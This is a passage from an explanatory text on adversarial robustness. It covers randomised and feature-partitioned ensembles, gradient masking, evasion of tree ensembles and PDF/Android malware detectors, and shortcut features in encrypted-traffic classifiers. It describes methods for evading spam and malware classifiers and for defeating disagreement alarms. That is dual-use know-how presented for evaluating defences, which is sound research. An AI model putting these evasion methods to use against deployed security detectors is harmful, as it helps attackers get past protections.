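For each input, a randomised ensemble picks one member at random, with fixed probabilities, and uses that member's answer rather than combining the answers of all its members. The attacker may know every member and every probability but can't know which member will get the input. The ensemble needs little computation because only one member runs for each input. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues used game theory to show that a randomised classifier can do better than any deterministic one against attackers who don't randomise. Their training method starts with an adversarially trained network and trains a second one on inputs altered to fool the first.

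Dbouk and Shanbhag reproduced the method's apparent success. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, a pair of small networks had a robust accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone. The attack was adaptive in that it accounted for the randomness by running PGD on the average loss, weighted by each member's probability.

They then proved that this attack can miss changes that would work. When the members are linear, following the gradient of the average loss amounts to attacking a blend of the members that the ensemble never uses. Suppose the ensemble flips a coin to choose between two members, and the attacker may move the input a distance of 1. Changing one feature by 0.9 fools the first member, and changing another by 0.9 fools the second. Moving the full distance along either feature therefore fools one member, which halves the ensemble's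 accuracy on that input. But the average gradient points halfway between the two features, so following it changes each by only 0.71 and fools neither member.

Giving PGD ten random starts made the ensemble look slightly more robust, at 63.0%. The extra starts found changes with a higher average loss, and those changes fooled fewer members.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most. It finds the smallest change to the input that crosses that member's decision boundary. It then tries adding the smallest such change for each remaining member, and keeps each addition only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. If the members are linear and all classify the input correctly, ARC always finds a change that lowers the expected accuracy whenever one exists within the budget. For neural networks, it repeats the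 procedure in small steps, treating each network as linear near the current input.

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained network | Randomised pair, PGD on average loss | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet (budget 4/255) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row the pair is less robust than the single network. The pairs used the first network about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, so on CIFAR-10 the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured robustness with ARC, using only the first network was best in every case. A randomised ensemble of three DVERGE members fell further, from 43.4% to 14.9%.

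Expected accuracy also overstates robustness if the attacker can try again. If a spam message fools one in ten members of the ensemble and the filter picks a member at random for each copy, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

### Gradient masking

Several of these defences looked strong because of gradient masking. The gradient near an input no longer pointed the attack towards the nearest change that would fool the model, although such a change still existed. Rounding colours has this effect, as do probabilities that flatten out near 100%. So did the nearly flat scores that stalled the first attacks on neural networks for PDF files. A defence can mask gradients even if its designers didn't intend it to.

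Boytsov and colleagues built an example to show how wrong a standard evaluation can be. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the cleaning network for at most one pass over the data, in extremely small steps. The cleaning network hardly changed the images and contained nothing known to disrupt gradients, yet one such model kept 88% of its original 91% accuracy under PGD. An attack that used only the frozen classifier's gradient reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

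To guard against gradient masking, AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and only compares the model's outputs for slightly different images. This attack cut the single model's accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues evaded it too, by combining three such models into a randomised ensemble. The same attack then left accuracy at 74%, presumably because it couldn't separate output changes caused by the image from those caused by a switch to a different member.

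In the most striking case, the classifiers behind the front parts had some adversarial training of their own. This ensemble correctly classified 94.4% of unaltered images and 90.8% of images altered by AutoAttack. The best entry at the time in a public ranking of defences, which uses AutoAttack and excludes randomised models, scored 71.1%. Boytsov and colleagues then generated altered images using only the classifiers and fed them to the full ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%. Both accuracies under attack come from a sample of 500 images, with margins of error of about three points.

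Masking leaves signs that a tester can look for:

- Accuracy should reach zero when the attacker may change every pixel completely. It did not for the models with front parts.
- An attack without gradients should not beat one with gradients. On ordinary adversarially trained networks it does worse.
- An attack that bypasses a suspicious component should not do much better than one that goes through it.

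Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows how hard it is to measure an ensemble's robustness reliably. The ensemble sits inside a single network, which receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. The third-highest result for each class becomes its final score, which limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also noted that attacks produced recognisable features of the target class, such as parts of a cat, which is typical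 of robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and measured accuracies of 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. To check the attack, they retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have a nearby input that the network classified differently, then ran the original evaluation on the modified network. The evaluation found such an input only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any conclusion about the defence.

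Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which has usable gradients, and applied the resulting images to the real defence. It also averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel the randomness. These are the results on 100 test images, as given in the version of February 2025:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
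| … aimed at a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … and averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) had reported 4% and 1% in the first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Each stage of that attack measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up to as much as ten times the limit. Fort found the error. For the corrected version, the researchers saved the altered images and checked them against the limit with a separate program.

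The defence had some robustness, since an ordinary network would score close to zero at this budget, but far less than first reported. The corrected figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them further.

### Ensembles of adversarially trained members

Results hold up better when the members have had adversarial training. Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles with such members at a budget of 0.03, where none of the other ensembles had reached 5%. For ensembles that average probabilities, the attack barely lowered the designers' figures:

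| Members | Clean accuracy | First reported | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| 8 | 86.7% | 40.8% | 39.4% |

Robust accuracy fell as the ensemble grew, and Yu and colleagues conclude that adding members can do harm. But clean accuracy rose by almost as much, so the larger ensembles may simply have traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy, like the classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues.

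The results of Boytsov and colleagues also suggest that the robustness comes mainly from adversarial training. Under the attack that bypassed the front part, single models with weak, medium and strong adversarial training scored 15%, 33% and 44%, while randomised ensembles of three scored 18%, 36% and 45%. The differences between the single models and the ensembles are within the margin of error.

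Deng and Mu give a theoretical reason to expect more from ensembles. Their theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two similar inputs from different classes. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it smooths the model's response to small changes. The theorem assumes that at least 42.5% of the time, each member gets one input of a pair right with high confidence and the other wrong with lower confidence, where the threshold between high and lower confidence is somewhere above 50%.

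Suppose a two-member ensemble classifies very similar pictures of a cat and a dog. The first member labels both pictures "cat", with 80% confidence on the cat picture and 60% on the dog picture. The second labels both "dog", with 80% confidence on the dog picture and 60% on the cat picture. Each member gets one picture wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives the correct label 60% for each picture, so the ensemble gets both right. Deng and Mu proved that, under their assumptions, two networks combined this way make fewer errors on ambiguous pairs, on average, than one network does.

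The proof covers ensembles of two fairly simple networks, which Deng and Mu list as a limitation. The proof also concerns errors on a fixed set of difficult inputs. An attacker who knows the ensemble can look for inputs on which both members favor the same wrong class, and the theorem doesn't bound how often such inputs exist.

Deng and Mu used the theory to design a further round of training, called iGAT. It generates inputs that fool the whole ensemble and trains one member on each, usually a member that already handles that input comparatively well. With eight members, the best one gets the input about half the time and the next best a quarter of the time. iGAT also adds a penalty for whichever member is most confidently wrong. At the standard budget of 8/255, iGAT raised an ADP ensemble's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4%, and its clean accuracy from 82.1% to 85.0%.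 Three other ensembles gained less than two points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 17%" is a relative increase, from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD.

Deng and Mu did not use an attack designed for ensembles. That may matter little, because MORA and AutoAttack gave almost identical results on the adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that averaged probabilities. A bigger gap is that Deng and Mu did not compare their ensemble with a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained network had the same architecture as Deng and Mu's eight members and scored 45.7% under PGD at the same budget, almost as much as the improved ensemble. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained and attacked their networks differently, but it does not suggest that eight networks are much more robust than one.

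Randomised smoothing is one kind of ensemble that comes with a guarantee. A single network, trained on noisy images, classifies many noisy copies of the input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the input below a certain straight-line (L2) distance can overturn it, however the attacker searches, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The guarantee covers attacks that change many pixels slightly, and each classification requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times.

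## Does it help if each ensemble member sees different features?

Every member of the ensembles in the last section received the whole input, so an attacker could often find one change that made them all misclassify it. If each member receives only some of the features, changing one feature affects only the members that use it.

### Random forests and boosted trees

Random forests vary the features available to each tree, but only mildly. A forest has hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Each split uses the best of a few randomly chosen features, often as few as the square root of the total number. When the dominant feature isn't among them, the tree has to split on something else, which creates decision paths that an ordinary greedy tree would never contain.

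In the spam example, the program would consider two of the six features at each split. The sender is one of the two a third of the time, and then the tree splits on it. The chance that the sender never comes up in three splits is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so about 70% of paths still depend on it. Boosted trees don't require even this much sampling.

A forest can therefore stay very sensitive to a few features. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) trained a forest of 100 trees on a collection of 4,600 emails with 57 features. The forest classified 96% of test emails correctly, but only 58% when an attacker could change any one feature and 18% when the attacker could change two.

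Tree ensembles have no gradient for an attacker to follow, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph found a way to compute the smallest change that evades them (*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, 2015). A tree only compares features with thresholds, so moving a feature between two neighbouring thresholds has no effect, and the attacker's options are finite. The method uses a yes-or-no variable for each comparison and another variable for each leaf, the end of a path through the tree, which holds a score. Constraints keep the comparisons consistent (a value below 0.2 is also below 0.5) and select the leaf that each tree's comparisons lead to. A last constraint requires the selected leaves' scores to add up to the wrong verdict. A standard solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance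 quickly, but the solver worked on ordinary forests.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The random forest and the boosted trees got at most 0.25% of test images wrong, while the linear classifiers got 1.5% wrong. Yet the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade by all four measures used, which were the number of pixels changed and three measures of the size of the changes. The researchers had only an approximate search for attacks on the neural network and a non-linear SVM, which may have made those two look too robust. But the linear classifiers held up better than the trees even though they were attacked with an exact method.

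They then hardened the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to do the most damage, and added the altered images to the training data with the correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the model was slightly more accurate than before and resisted sparse attacks better than any of the seven original models. But, as in other cases, protecting it against sparse attacks had made it easier to evade with small changes to many pixels.

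Later methods choose each split by how well it separates the classes after the attacker has responded. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) applied this idea to single trees and boosted trees. *Treant* (2019) chooses the split with the smallest loss under attack and restricts later splits so that they don't undo the protection. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) accounts for some features being harder for the attacker to change than others.

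In the spam example, suppose spammers can forge the sender but can't change the words. In unaltered mail, splitting on the sender reduces impurity by 0.405, and splitting on a word reduces it by 0.180. If all spam has a forged sender, the reduction from splitting on the sender drops to 0.013, so a tree trained to account for the attack would split on a word first.

### One vote for each group of features

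A stricter design divides the features into groups that don't overlap, trains one model on each group and takes a vote. Each changed feature can then corrupt only one vote. Suppose 20 of 25 models classify a file as malicious and 5 as harmless. At worst, a changed feature moves one vote from the larger side to the smaller, which cuts the lead by two. After seven changes the vote is 13 to 12 and the verdict still stands, but an eighth change could reverse it. In general, a verdict survives any

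(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

changed features, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) calls this design feature partition aggregation. The guarantee holds however much each feature changes and whatever the attacker knows. Because it follows from counting votes, a weak test attack can't inflate it the way weak attacks inflated the measured robustness of many ensembles in the last section. It still holds if the attacker has also altered the same features throughout the training data, provided the labels are intact. But it guarantees only that the ensemble's prediction won't change, and the original prediction may have been wrong.

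Filter B from the spam example already works this way, with five one-word models and a majority vote. A designer could add the sender by putting it in a group with one of the words. The model for that group would follow the sender, which is more accurate, and the sender would then have one vote in five. If every feature is equally easy to change, the filters catch these shares of spam:

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
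|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A (sender decides) | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter B (five words) | 94% | 74% | 33% | 0% |
| Sender and four words, one vote each | 97% | 80% | 39% | 0% |

The new filter beats both of the others because the sender still contributes but can no longer decide the verdict alone. However, it is less accurate than the best way to combine all six features, which gives the sender more weight than a word and gets 98% right.

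### What the guarantee costs

The tradeoff is much worse on real data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their design on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 1,024 pixels each, and counted each pixel as one feature. The last column below gives the number of pixels an attacker can change arbitrarily while at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to get the correct label.

| Models | Pixels per model | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed for half the images |
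|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 0 pixels |
| 5 | about 205 | 91.5% | 2 pixels |
| 25 | about 41 | 78.7% | 8 pixels |
| 55 | about 19 | 70.4% | 10 pixels |
| 115 | about 9 | 62.4% | 11 pixels |
| 250 | about 4 | 53.3% | 4 pixels |

Adding models forces an attacker to corrupt more votes, but each model sees less of each image and makes more mistakes. Beyond about 115 models, the mistakes outweigh the extra votes. With 25 models, the strongest possible guarantee is that altering up to 12 pixels can't change the prediction. This guarantee requires a unanimous vote, which a quarter of the images received.

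With ten classes, many models vote for neither of the two leading classes, and those votes do nothing to protect the ensemble's prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tried a run-off, in which every model votes between the two leading classes. This raised the best guarantee from 11 pixels to 13 with almost no effect on accuracy.

The main alternative to feature partition aggregation is randomised ablation, a relative of randomised smoothing that classifies an image many times with most of its pixels hidden. At its best, randomised ablation guaranteed robustness to changes in 10 pixels for half the images, with a clean accuracy of 64.7%. Feature partition aggregation reached the same guarantee with a clean accuracy of 75.0%. It was also hundreds of times faster, because it runs each of its models once per image, while randomised ablation needs up to 100,000 runs.

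For tables of measurements, the guarantees covered changes to fewer features. A single model predicting the temperature from 128 features was within 3°C 92.6% of the time. An ensemble with a guarantee against changes to four features in half the cases succeeded 76.1% of the time. For house prices, a guarantee against changes to three of 352 features lowered the success rate from 88.1% to 65.5%.

How the designer divides the features matters a lot for images. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels spaced evenly across the picture, which amounts to a coarse copy of the whole. With 25 models, 53.0% of images then had a guarantee that held for at least 8 changed pixels, compared with 42.5% when they divided the pixels at random. Letting the groups overlap gives each model more varied information, but one changed feature then corrupts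 several votes. Overlapping groups did slightly better than random ones and usually worse than evenly spaced ones.

### Forests with separate features

Calzavara and colleagues built a forest on the same principle. The designer chooses b, the number of changed features the forest should withstand. The program randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 groups and grows one tree on each, then repeats this with new random groups for r rounds. An attacker who changes b features can affect at most b trees in each round, which leaves at least b + 1 untouched, so most of the trees in the whole forest are unaffected.

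Unaffected trees can still be wrong. With b = 1 and 33 rounds, the forest has 99 trees, and one changed feature can corrupt 33 of them. A correct prediction is certain to survive only if at least 83 trees voted for it before the attack. The guarantee is therefore most useful when nearly every group contains good features. Calzavara and colleagues point out that no training method can produce an accurate model if the attacker can change as many features as there are good ones.

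On the spam data, they compared this forest with an ordinary one and with the random subspace method, which gives each tree its own random sample of the features (here 20%). They searched all the changes that could affect a tree's comparisons, so the figures don't depend on how good an attack was.

| Forest of about 100 trees | No change | 1 feature changed | 2 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
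| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random subspace method | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Separate groups, b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Separate groups, b = 2 | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Separate groups, b = 4 | 88% | 83% | 77% |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary forest comes from limiting which features a tree can use at all, rather than which it can use at each split. Strictly separate feature groups add little against one change and up to seven points against two. Planning for a stronger attacker than expected also helped, since the forest built for four changes did better against two than the forest built for two. On a small breast tumour dataset, the ordinary forest was much less fragile, falling only from 96% to 80% after two changes, and separate groups raised the 80% to 90%.

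### Training a second network on what the first ignored

These designs group the features before training. Morwani and colleagues instead separated the features according to which ones a first network learned to use. Their method, OrthoP, finds the few directions in that network's weights that account for most of its behaviour, removes those directions from the data, trains a second network on what is left and averages the two networks' scores. They used it on the small photograph classifiers with 2,048 features described earlier.

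The researchers measured how much the two networks differed by counting the mistakes they shared. On one two-class task, the less accurate of two ordinarily trained networks repeated 96% of the other's mistakes. With OrthoP the share fell to 79%, which is still high for networks that use different directions. When the researchers added random noise to the features, the OrthoP pair kept its accuracy much better than an ordinary pair.

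Random noise is a far weaker test than an adaptive attack. With 2,048 features, only about one forty-fifth of the noise's length falls along any one direction, while an attacker can put the whole change in the most harmful direction. The two networks' directions are at right angles, so if fooling either network alone takes a change of length 1, a combined change of length about 1.4 should fool both. A guarantee based on voting doesn't apply either, because each direction mixes many features, so changing one feature can affect both networks. Morwani and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

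### Random choices among overlapping groups

RESSAP, a defence from June 2026, combines different feature subsets with the random selection that failed in the last section. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, start from an existing classifier and give each feature two scores:

importance = drop in accuracy when the feature is shuffled / total of these drops over all features

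robustness = 1 − (change in accuracy when the feature gets a little noise / total of these changes over all features)

The sum of the two is the feature's resilience. The program ranks the features by each of the three scores and builds subsets from the top of each ranking, ranging from one feature to all of them. It trains one model on each subset, with noise added to the data. For each query, it picks a third of the models at random and adds up their probabilities.

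The resilience score doesn't distinguish a dominant feature from an irrelevant one. A dominant feature causes nearly all the loss of accuracy in both tests, so its importance is close to 1 and its robustness close to 0. An irrelevant feature has an importance of 0 and a robustness of 1, so both get a resilience of about 1. The score also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change a feature. Because every subset starts from the top of a ranking, the highest-ranked features appear in many models, and changing one of them can corrupt many votes.

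The attack in this test used only the classifier's verdicts, sending many queries to find the decision boundary. It succeeded every time against an ordinary SVM and 32.5% of the time against RESSAP. RESSAP was also more accurate on unaltered data, at 96.5% compared with 94.2%. Choosing the subsets by score contributed most, since the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time without it, compared with 35.6% without the random choice of models.

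RESSAP took more queries to evade than the SVM for 78% of inputs, compared with 65.5% without the random choice. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues plot the numbers of queries but don't state them, so it is hard to say how much more work the attacker had to do.

These results are preliminary because the researchers used only 600 artificial points with ten features, and tested one attack and no rival defence. The attack locates the boundary by repeated halving, so a single inconsistent answer can send it the wrong way. An adaptive attacker would send each query several times and use the most common answer. With three of the ten models chosen each time, there are only 120 possible combinations to average over.

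### Disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble whose members see different features can also help by refusing to decide. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, argue that members trained on different features tend to disagree about inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that many evasion attempts are of this kind. If v is the share of members that vote "malicious", they define agreement as

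A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. When A is below a threshold, usually 50%, the verdict is "uncertain". This covers votes between 25% and 75%.

They tested the idea on PDFRate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF files using 202 features. The attacks added decoy features to 100 malicious files. When the attacker knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier, fewer than half the trees voted "malicious" on 95 of the files, which would normally have passed as harmless. With the alarm, 33 passed and the rest were marked uncertain. When the attacker didn't know the training data or the type of classifier, at most 10 passed.

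In 100,000 documents from a real network, the alarm also flagged 1.6% of the harmless files with a smaller training set and 0.5% with a larger one. Even at the lower rate, somebody would have to examine 455 harmless files, more than the 273 malicious documents in the whole collection. When Smutz and Stavrou added 200 flagged files with correct labels to the smaller training set, the share of harmless files flagged fell from 1.6% to 0.2%, about as low as when they added 10,000 unselected files.

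The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and extra work. In one of the attacks on the version with the larger training set:

| Agreement required | Attacks that pass as harmless | Harmless files flagged as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0% |
| 30% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.3% |

Disagreement also helped detect new malware that nobody had disguised. Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest on Drebin's Android data, leaving out one malware family at a time. On average, the forest flagged 83% of the omitted family as malicious or uncertain, while Drebin's linear detector caught 51%. But the forest was uncertain about 4.5% of harmless apps.

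In Smutz and Stavrou's tests, giving ensemble members different features helped far more than giving them different training examples. They built ensembles of 100 SVMs and tested them on files designed to evade a single SVM. When each member saw a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged at least 92% of these files and cleared 93% of harmless ones. When each member saw all the features but only part of the training data, the ensemble flagged none of the evasive files. The results were sensitive to the share of features each member saw. With 12.5%, the ensemble flagged at most 5% of the evasive files, and with 7.5%, it cleared only 41% of the harmless ones.

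An adaptive attacker will try to make the members agree by changing the file until more than three-quarters of the trees vote "harmless", rather than stopping at half. Smutz and Stavrou considered random forests too complex for gradient-based attacks, but the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues doesn't need gradients. An attacker could adapt it to evade the alarm just by raising the score required in the last constraint. An attack by He and colleagues had already produced unanimous wrong answers from an ensemble of specialist networks. The alarm does make the attacker imitate harmless files more closely, but none of these experiments included an attack designed to get past it, so they don't show how much harder that is.

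Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) report in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that, for each of 500 malicious files, their search program found working variants that PDFRate or Hidost classified as harmless. It is easier for a variant to be classified as harmless than to avoid being flagged as uncertain, so some of those variants might still have been flagged.

The alarm fails if the features don't capture the attack. In another test, the attacker hid a malicious PDF inside the compressed part of a harmless one, which PDFRate didn't unpack. The trees had only the harmless file's features to classify and most agreed, so 81 of 100 files passed even with the larger training set. When the hidden file was unpacked, at least 97% of the trees voted it malicious.

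### Groups must be separately costly to change

All these designs assume that an attacker needs extra effort to change each additional group of features. The vote guarantee is based on the number of changed features, but a single action can change many. For example, if a designer has divided a long list of features at random among 25 models, the transplanted code that adds 20 features to an Android app will affect about 14 of the groups. A majority of 20 to 5 is guaranteed to survive no more than seven corrupted votes, so one transplant could be enough to reverse it. Padding network packets can have the same effect on a traffic classifier.

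The remedy is to put features that change together in the same group, so that one action by an attacker affects only one vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network of sensors, in which an attacker who takes over one sensor controls only that sensor's measurements. Their image tests used evenly spaced groups, which assign neighbouring pixels to different models, so a sticker that changes a patch of pixels can affect several votes. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, their best ensemble guaranteed the right answer for 41% of images. A defence designed for a single patch guaranteed it for 60%, but its guarantee doesn't extend to changes scattered across the image.

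Grouping features that change together can reduce accuracy. Evenly spaced pixels work well because each model gets a sample of the whole image, whereas a group of features from one source may contain little useful information. There may also be too few sources. When spammers moved their text into pictures, they hid every word at once. The five-vote filter would have lost its four votes based on wording, and the one based on the sender could not have outvoted them. Because spammers can change all the wording in one step, the example has only two groups, the sender and the wording, and a majority vote needs at least three to survive the loss of one.

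## Which features do encrypted-traffic classifiers depend on?

Encrypted network traffic also gives a classifier only a few separate sources of information. Data travels over the internet in packets, each with a header, which holds instructions for routers and the receiving computer, and a payload, which holds the content. Encryption scrambles the payload but leaves most of the header readable, and an observer can still record the size, direction and timing of every packet. The classifier has to use this information to work out which application, website or piece of malware produced the traffic.

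Network operators classify traffic to manage their networks and keep services running well. Security teams do it to find malware, and investigators do it to find communications they may lawfully intercept. The adversary may therefore be a malware author or somebody who wants to browse in private. Reading the content used to be enough to classify traffic, but by October 2024 Chrome loaded more than 93% of web pages over an encrypted connection, according to Google figures cited in *SoK*, a review by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025).

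### What an observer still sees

Most encrypted web traffic uses TLS, a protocol in which two computers agree on keys through a short exchange called a handshake. The first message, the ClientHello, lists the encryption methods that the client supports. It usually names the website as well, since one server may host many. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Handshakes Go Dark*, set out what a passive observer can see under each version:

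| | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with encrypted ClientHello | QUIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | visible | visible | visible | visible |
| Packet sizes, directions, timing | visible | visible | visible | visible |
| TCP sequence numbers and timestamps | visible | visible | visible | not used |
| Server name | visible | visible | hidden | recoverable |
| Server's certificate | visible | hidden | hidden | hidden |
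| Content | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |

QUIC is a newer protocol that does not use TCP, the older protocol for delivering packets reliably and in order. It encrypts the ClientHello, but with keys that anyone can derive from public information.

### How a packet gives away its connection

Some visible fields are shortcuts created by how researchers collected or divided the data. The clearest example is the server name. Researchers often use it to label the connections in a dataset, so a classifier that receives the name can get the label directly from it.

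Sequence numbers leak the label less directly. TCP numbers the bytes of each connection, starting from a random value between zero and about 4.3 billion. A one-megabyte download raises the number by only about a million, and another connection has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of starting in that range. Packets with similar numbers therefore almost always belong to the same connection. If a researcher puts some of a connection's packets in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can match them up and copy the label. Acknowledgment numbers, which count the bytes received, leak the label in the same way, as do TCP timestamps and the IP identifier, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe as a packet counter that also starts at a random value in each session. These fields don't help a deployed classifier, because it sees only new connections.

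In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) studied models pre-trained on unlabelled traffic, mostly by filling in missing bytes, and then trained further on labelled examples. The best known is ET-BERT, which adapts a language model to packets. It had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet belonged to.

| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets divided at random between training and test data | 97.4% |
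| Same model, with sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps randomised in the test data | 19.5% |
| Model retrained and tested without those fields | 52.2% |
| Whole connections kept in either the training or the test data | 28.0% |

The drop to 19.5% shows how heavily the trained model relied on the three fields. They act as one dominant feature, although proving this strictly would also require the opposite test, keeping these fields intact and randomising all the others. Simplicity bias doesn't obviously explain the result, because a rule that matches packets to thousands of connections needs many cuts along each field. A more likely reason is that a single encrypted packet contains little else to learn from. Pre-training contributed almost nothing, since a copy of ET-BERT trained from random weights scored 97.1%.

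Four other pre-trained models also did badly once Zhao and colleagues kept training and test connections separate, scoring between 37% and 44%. But these scores were for classifying single packets, which is unusually hard. When the models classified whole connections, with the same separation, all five scored between 55% and 91%. The best, netFound, also uses packet sizes and the intervals between packets.

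### Addresses are a different kind of leak

When training and test data come from different connections, sequence numbers no longer help a classifier, but a website's address still can because it can be the same in every connection. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest on ordinary header fields and tested it on new connections to the 120 websites. Its macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, was 78.0% with addresses and 39.4% without. They had also built a pre-trained model, Pcap-Encoder, to read headers and ignore payloads. Removing the payload changed its score from 63.7% to 63.6%, while removing the addresses cut it to 13.0%.

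Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. Keeping addresses and ports in the data raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 on whole connections from 60.0% to 85.2%, and that of a similar model, YaTC, from 74.4% to 92.9%.

An address may be useful evidence for an operator who watches one network and retrains often. It becomes less reliable when a site changes its hosting company or shares a server with other sites.

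Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid fields from ET-BERT and YaTC. For each experiment they retrained the model, which then had to choose among ten websites. The arrows below show average accuracy before and after they randomised the fields. Addresses and ports are random from the start in every row but the first. The starting figures differ because each row covers only the input formats that its leak could affect, and the last row averages their published results.

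| Fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | 96% → 51% | 90% → 62% |
| Server name | 17% → 16% | 44% → 38% |
| IP identifier, checksum, sequence and acknowledgment numbers | 63% → 57% | 60% → 55% |
| TCP timestamps and window size | 63% → 57% | 60% → 56% |
| All of these | 63% → 49% | 60% → 49% |

The small effect of the server name is weak evidence of how much the name matters to models that receive it. ET-BERT's input usually stopped before the name, and its 17% accuracy was barely better than guessing. YaTC takes in more bytes and lost more accuracy without the name. Browsers also put the name in different places, so a fixed-length input sometimes misses it.

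Retraining makes these drops hard to compare with ET-BERT's fall to 19.5%. A retrained model can switch to other fields, so the drop measures only the information that the remaining fields lack. For example, on single packets from the TLS 1.3 dataset that Zhao and colleagues also used, ET-BERT scored 97% with addresses and ports hidden. It scored 96% when the sequence-number group was also hidden, 94% when the timestamp group was hidden instead, and 83% when both were hidden. The model could use either group when the other was hidden, so a researcher who hides one group at a time will underestimate the importance of both.

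The same experiments tested the claim behind many of these models that imperfect encryption leaves patterns in the payload. Given only the encrypted payload, ET-BERT scored 12% and YaTC 30%. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, YaTC's score rose to 39%. YaTC had been using payload length, and the encrypted bytes were noise.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has listed

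All these audits began with fields that experts already suspected. Trustee, a tool from Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, instead turns a trained model into a small decision tree that an expert can read. It works in five steps:

1. Label the training data with the model's own answers and train a tree on a random part of it.
2. Find inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, add them to the data with the model's answers, and train again.
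3. After several rounds, keep the tree that agrees with the model most often.
4. Cut it down to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
5. Repeat the whole process and choose the tree that agrees best with the others.

If a few fields are enough to reproduce most of the model's answers, the model may have learned a shortcut or, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the task may just be easy. They suggest removing the top field, retraining the model and extracting a new tree, which again shows whether other fields can take over. Finding a shortcut proves that the model has a problem, but failing to find one doesn't rule problems out. Because of masking, the tree may also leave out a field that the model uses and show a near-duplicate instead.

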